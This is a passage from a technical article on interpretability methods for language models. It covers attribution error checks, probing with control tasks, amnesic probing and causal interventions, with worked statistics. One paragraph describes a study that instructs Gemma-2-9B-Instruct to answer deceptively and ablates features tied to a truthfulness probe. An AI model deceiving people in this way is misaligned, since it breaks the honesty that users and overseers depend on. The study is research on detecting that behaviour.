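The researcher can therefore add components whose estimates look suspicious. To find them, Zhang and Wang divide the size of the second-order term by the size of the estimate. In Pythia-410M, a ratio above 0.3 flagged 40% of components, including 89% of those whose estimates were off by more than half. About two thirds of the flagged components were false alarms. The ratio was less reliable for the quarter of components with the smallest effects, and minor components fall in that quarter.

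For estimates near zero, Zhang and Wang recommend absolute error bounds instead. The second-order term alone isn't enough to bound the error. If the softmax example starts from a score of 12 instead of 8, that term is only 0.0006 nats, although the true effect is still 0.88. Heads with saturated attention are worth ablating whatever their estimates are, and the researcher should count them separately from the random sample.

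A researcher can ablate each component instead of using attribution if there are few enough of them, as with the heads of GPT-2 small. Tan and colleagues, whose model had 448 heads, first patched whole layers and then tested single heads in the layers that had an effect. This avoids linearisation error, but the first stage can miss heads whose opposing effects cancel within a layer, so a random sample of heads from the rejected layers needs testing too.

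## Whether probing is evidence of any effect

Unlike gradient attribution, which roughly estimates a component's effect on the network's output, probing doesn't involve the output. The researcher records a component's activations on many inputs, trains a small classifier (the probe) to predict some property of the inputs from those activations, and measures its accuracy on inputs it wasn't trained on. High accuracy means that the property can be predicted from the activations, but it doesn't show whether the rest of the network uses that information.

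### Readable and used

Suppose a probe reads an attention head's output and predicts whether a sentence is in the past or the present tense. On 10,000 held-out sentences, half in each tense, the probe gets 5,200 right. The accuracy of guessing would have a standard error of $\sqrt{0.5\times0.5/10{,}000}=0.005$, so 52% is four standard errors above chance (p ≈ 0.00006). This is strong evidence that the head's output carries some information about tense.

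If the head were in the last layer and the probe read its output at the third token, that output's effect on the final prediction would be a structural zero, even if the probe were 99% accurate.

The toy network shows that probing and effect can mismatch in both directions. If unit A's outgoing weight were 0, A would have no effect, but a probe on it could still predict perfectly whether $u+v$ exceeds 1. With its actual weight of 0.02, A changes the output whenever it is active. Yet if $u$ and $v$ are independent and uniform, no probe on A can beat chance at the network's task, determining whether $u$ is larger than $v$, because swapping $u$ and $v$ doesn't change A's activation.

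A probe's accuracy may also depend largely on something other than the property of interest. In *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers*, Carmichael (2026) trained linear probes to predict a language model's loss at each token. In GPT-2 small, the rank correlation between the probe's score and the loss fell from 0.514 to 0.289 when Carmichael controlled for the model's confidence in its top prediction and the length of the activation vector. Across 14 models, these controls removed 60% of the correlation on average, so most of what the probes detected was already visible in the output.

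### Controls on the probe itself

As with the randomised copies of BERT, a probe can learn a task itself from activations that merely identify the input. Hewitt and Liang (2019) introduced a check for this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. They trained probes to predict parts of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag, which it kept wherever it occurred, and trained the same kind of probe to predict the tags. A probe can do well on this task only by memorising each word's tag. Hewitt and Liang called the difference between the two accuracies selectivity.

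| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The probe with 1,000 hidden units is very slightly more accurate than the linear one, but it learns arbitrary tags almost as well as real ones, so its accuracy is much weaker evidence about ELMo. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) subtracts the linear probe's selectivity from the nonlinear probe's and takes a negative gap to mean that the extra capacity is picking up spurious correlations. The gap here is −21.5.

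A control task has to give the probe the same shortcut as the real task. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict whether patching in a hidden state from a chain of reasoning will succeed. States from early in the chain succeed more often, so a probe could score well just by recognising a state's position. The study therefore trains control probes on labels shuffled among states at the same position. All 50 real probes beat these controls, by an average of 0.28 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 in Qwen 2.5 7B, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

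*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, says high selectivity shows that the activations encode the property. It is less safe to infer from low selectivity that the probe learned the task on its own. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) got 74% on random tags with a probe that its other tests had suggested was selective. The paper questions the assumption that activations can't encode a random labelling. If they encode which word is present, they also encode any label that depends only on the word.

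In 2020, Elena Voita and Ivan Titov proposed measuring description length instead of accuracy. Description length is the number of bits needed to transmit the labels to someone who has the activations, including the bits needed to describe the probe. This measure guards against accuracy that comes from a complicated probe.

Description length is a demanding test for weak signals. Sending 10,000 balanced labels directly takes 10,000 bits. A probe that is right 52% of the time, and assigns its answers that probability, reduces this by about 11.5 bits. But a common approximation adds $\tfrac12\log_2 n$ bits for each fitted weight, or 6.6 bits here, so even a probe with two weights would make the total description longer. Yet 52% accuracy is four standard errors above chance, so failing to shorten the description doesn't show that the information is absent. Nor would shortening it show that the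 network uses the information.

### Removing what the probe reads

Further work made it harder to infer from a probe's accuracy that a model uses the property being probed. According to *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020), Ravichander and colleagues (2021) found that models encode linguistic properties that their task doesn't require.

Elazar and colleagues' method removes the property from the activations and measures how the model's predictions change. They train a linear probe, project the directions it used out of the activations, and train another probe on what remains. They repeat this until no linear probe does noticeably better than always guessing the most common label. For comparison, they remove the same number of random directions.

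They applied this to BERT's last layer, both with the target word visible in the input and with it masked, as it mostly is in BERT's training. These are some of their results:

| Property removed | Target word | Probe accuracy (commonest label) | Word accuracy before | After removal | After random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | visible | 92.3% (31.8%) | 94.1% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
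| Ends of phrases | visible | 83.1% (58.5%) | 94.0% | 94.3% | 93.9% |
| Ends of phrases | masked | 83.2% (58.5%) | 57.7% | 56.2% | 57.3% |
| Grammatical relations | masked | 71.2% (11.4%) | 57.0% | 4.7% | 4.7% |

When the word was visible, probes could easily find the ends of phrases, but removing that information did not worsen BERT's predictions. Elazar and colleagues conclude that BERT doesn't use it at this point when predicting words. When the word was masked, removing the information lowered accuracy by 1.5 percentage points and gave a KL divergence of 0.13, compared with 0.4 points and 0.04 for removing random directions. These figures have no confidence intervals, but they suggest a small effect that did not show up in the easier task.

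The procedure removed too much when it targeted grammatical relations, taking out 820 directions, counting repeats, from a vector with only 768 dimensions. Removing random directions did exactly as much damage, so the experiment can't show whether BERT uses these relations.

Elazar and colleagues also report no significant correlation between probe accuracy and a property's importance for word prediction (p = 0.871). But they tested only six properties, and with six points a rank correlation has to reach almost 0.9 to be significant at the 5% level. The phrase boundary result is better evidence that a property can be readable by a probe and still matter little for word prediction.

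### Removing too little or too much

A probe's direction is often only one of several places where the network stores the information. *Refit the Probe* illustrates this with a layer that stores a binary property $y$ twice, as $h=(y,y)$. If the probe reads only the first number, projecting out its direction leaves $(0,y)$. When later layers read the second number, the output doesn't change, and a researcher may conclude that the network doesn't use $y$. When later layers read the first number, performance collapses, and she may conclude that the network needs $y$, although a new probe could still read $y$ from the second number.

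The paper tested this on 60 small networks trained on tasks such as parity, where the network tracks whether it has seen an odd number of ones. After one direction was removed, a newly trained probe was within 0.02 of the original accuracy in 58 of the networks. On parity and a task about composing permutations, removing one direction lowered performance by at most 4.9%. The paper then removed directions repeatedly, as Elazar and colleagues did. In nine of ten combinations of task and architecture, this eliminated 78% to 98% of the networks' above-chance accuracy, while removing random subspaces of the same size lowered it by at most 4%. The effect of removing one direction had appeared negligible because the removal was incomplete.

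In one parity network, removing 23 directions reduced a new probe's accuracy to 51.4% without harming the network's performance. This is better evidence that the network doesn't need the property in linear form at that layer, but a nonlinear copy could remain.

Thorough removal can itself harm performance. On a bracket-matching task, the procedure removed 100 of a layer's 128 directions, and removing 100 random ones reduced above-chance accuracy by 31% to 64%. A small effect of the property would be hard to see against so much damage. Removal can also delete information about correlated properties. For example, a word's position in the sentence correlates with its grammatical role, so deleting the role deletes some information about position. To check for this, Elazar and colleagues gave the correct labels back to the model and retrained its final step. If performance recovers, the missing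 property can account for the damage, although the method may have removed other things too.

*How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (2024) compared leading methods and found that all of them face a tradeoff between completely removing the target property and leaving other information intact. Interventions that change a property to a different value were more complete and reliable than those that delete it. More powerful methods don't necessarily solve the problem, because they may also do more collateral damage, as *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) warns.

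Incomplete removal and unrelated damage both matter most for small effects. Suppose an intervention removes 80% of a property's effect and does 0.002 nats of unrelated damage. The experiment then measures 0.0052 nats if the true effect is 0.004 nats, and 0.002 nats if the true effect is zero.

### Probing as a way to find candidates

Probing is still a sensible first step because it takes little compute. One run per input records every component's activations, which researchers can reuse to probe for any number of properties. Probing also finds better candidates than random choice would. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) studied a linear probe for truthfulness in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, which they had instructed to answer deceptively about factual statements. They ranked 16,384 sparse-autoencoder features by how closely each aligned with the probe's direction,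 and separately by how sensitive the model's true-or-false answer was to each feature. The top 100 features in the two rankings had 12 in common, about 20 times as many as expected by chance.

Tiwari and colleagues then ablated groups of features. Removing between 16 and 54 features that ranked highly on both lists changed the model's answer on 13% to 27% of statements. Removing features that ranked highly only for the probe changed the answer on 6%, and removing random features changed it on 1%. They describe the probe-only features as changing the probe's reading but not the model's behaviour.

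The probe-only features evidently have an effect, though a smaller one than the shared features. Over five repetitions, ablating them changed 5.9% of answers on average, with a standard deviation of 1.6 points, compared with 1.0% for random features. When Tiwari and colleagues ranked the features on half of the data and ablated them on the other half, probe-only features changed 8.5% of answers and shared ones changed 12.2%. Random features are a low baseline here, however, because a sparse feature is inactive on most inputs, and ablating it then removes nothing.

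*Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026) tests models by asking whether one event causes another, then asking the same question with the events reversed. It pairs each probe with two interventions. One projects the probe's subspace out of the hidden state, and the other swaps the value along that subspace. The swap tests whether the output follows the encoded answer, which removing the subspace can't show on its own. The paper concludes that models can encode the causal direction even when their yes-or-no answers fail to express it.

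### When a failure to decode means something

The best argument for probing is that a probe's failure can be informative. Elazar and colleagues write that if a probe predicts a property no better than chance, the model can't use information about that property. This is true of the best possible probe, if it has access to everything that the later layers can read. If the best possible probe for a balanced yes-or-no property is 51% accurate, the distributions of the component's activations in the two cases overlap by 98%. No later computation that reads only this component can then predict the property with more than 51% accuracy.

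However, later layers usually read several components together. Suppose one component stores a random bit and another stores whether that bit equals $y$. Neither component alone provides any information about $y$, but together they determine it. A component can also have an effect without carrying the property in question, as unit A did. Failure to decode tense from a head limits what the head can contribute about tense, but doesn't rule out other effects.

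Even this limited conclusion requires an adequate probe, which depends on three things:

- **Held-out data.** A linear probe on 768 numbers can generally fit any labels for 769 items, so accuracy on the training data means little. Related items also have to stay together. *Causal Tongue-Tie* keeps each question and its reversed version in the same part of the data. If one were used for training and the other for testing, a probe that memorised the first might give the second the same, wrong answer, which could hide information that is really there.
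- **Sample size.** If a probe's true accuracy is 50%, the researcher needs about 15,400 test items for an 80% chance of showing that it is below 51%. The training set matters separately. In a Qwen model with 896-dimensional activations, Carmichael's probe found almost no signal with fewer than about 400,000 training tokens, but a clear one with more than about 540,000. The low estimates barely varied between repetitions, so a narrow interval was no protection. Accuracy should have stopped rising with more training data before anyone calls the failure informative.
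- **Capacity.** If a property depends on whether two activations have the same sign, a linear probe may score 50% while a probe with a hidden layer scores 100%. The researcher should try both.

Carmichael compared the two kinds of probe with an equivalence test. For each of ten models, he took the correlation with loss, after the controls for confidence and vector length, and subtracted the linear probe's value from the value for a probe with a hidden layer. The margin was ±0.03, twice the largest difference that choosing another of a model's three best layers would make. The test treats the ten models as the sample, so equivalence requires that

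$$|\bar\Delta|+1.833\,\frac{s_\Delta}{\sqrt{10}}<0.03,$$

where $\bar\Delta$ is the average gap and $s_\Delta$ its standard deviation across models. The multiplier is 1.833 instead of 1.645 because there are only ten models. If the average gap were zero, the standard deviation would have to be below 0.052. If the average were 0.02, it would have to be below 0.017. The data passed, which establishes that the average gap is negligible at this margin.

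The result applies to probes trained with matched settings. When Carmichael tuned the nonlinear probe separately, it beat the linear one by 0.014 to 0.067, and by more than 0.03 in 8 of 11 comparisons. The average gain is 0.038, which is outside the margin, so the tuned probes would fail the same test. A nonlinear probe may perform below its potential when trained with settings that suit a linear one.

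Tuning the probes matters less for Carmichael's claim that some models have lost the signal, because even the tuned probes reached only 0.102 to 0.172 in those models, below the 0.21 he treats as healthy. These scores suggest that the signal is weak rather than absent. In Pythia-1.4B, the linear probe scored 0.106, while ten probes trained on shuffled labels averaged −0.002 with a standard deviation of 0.036. The real probe beat all ten, but ten shuffles can't give a p-value below 1/11, so this test would need more shuffles to show by itself that the remaining signal isn't zero.
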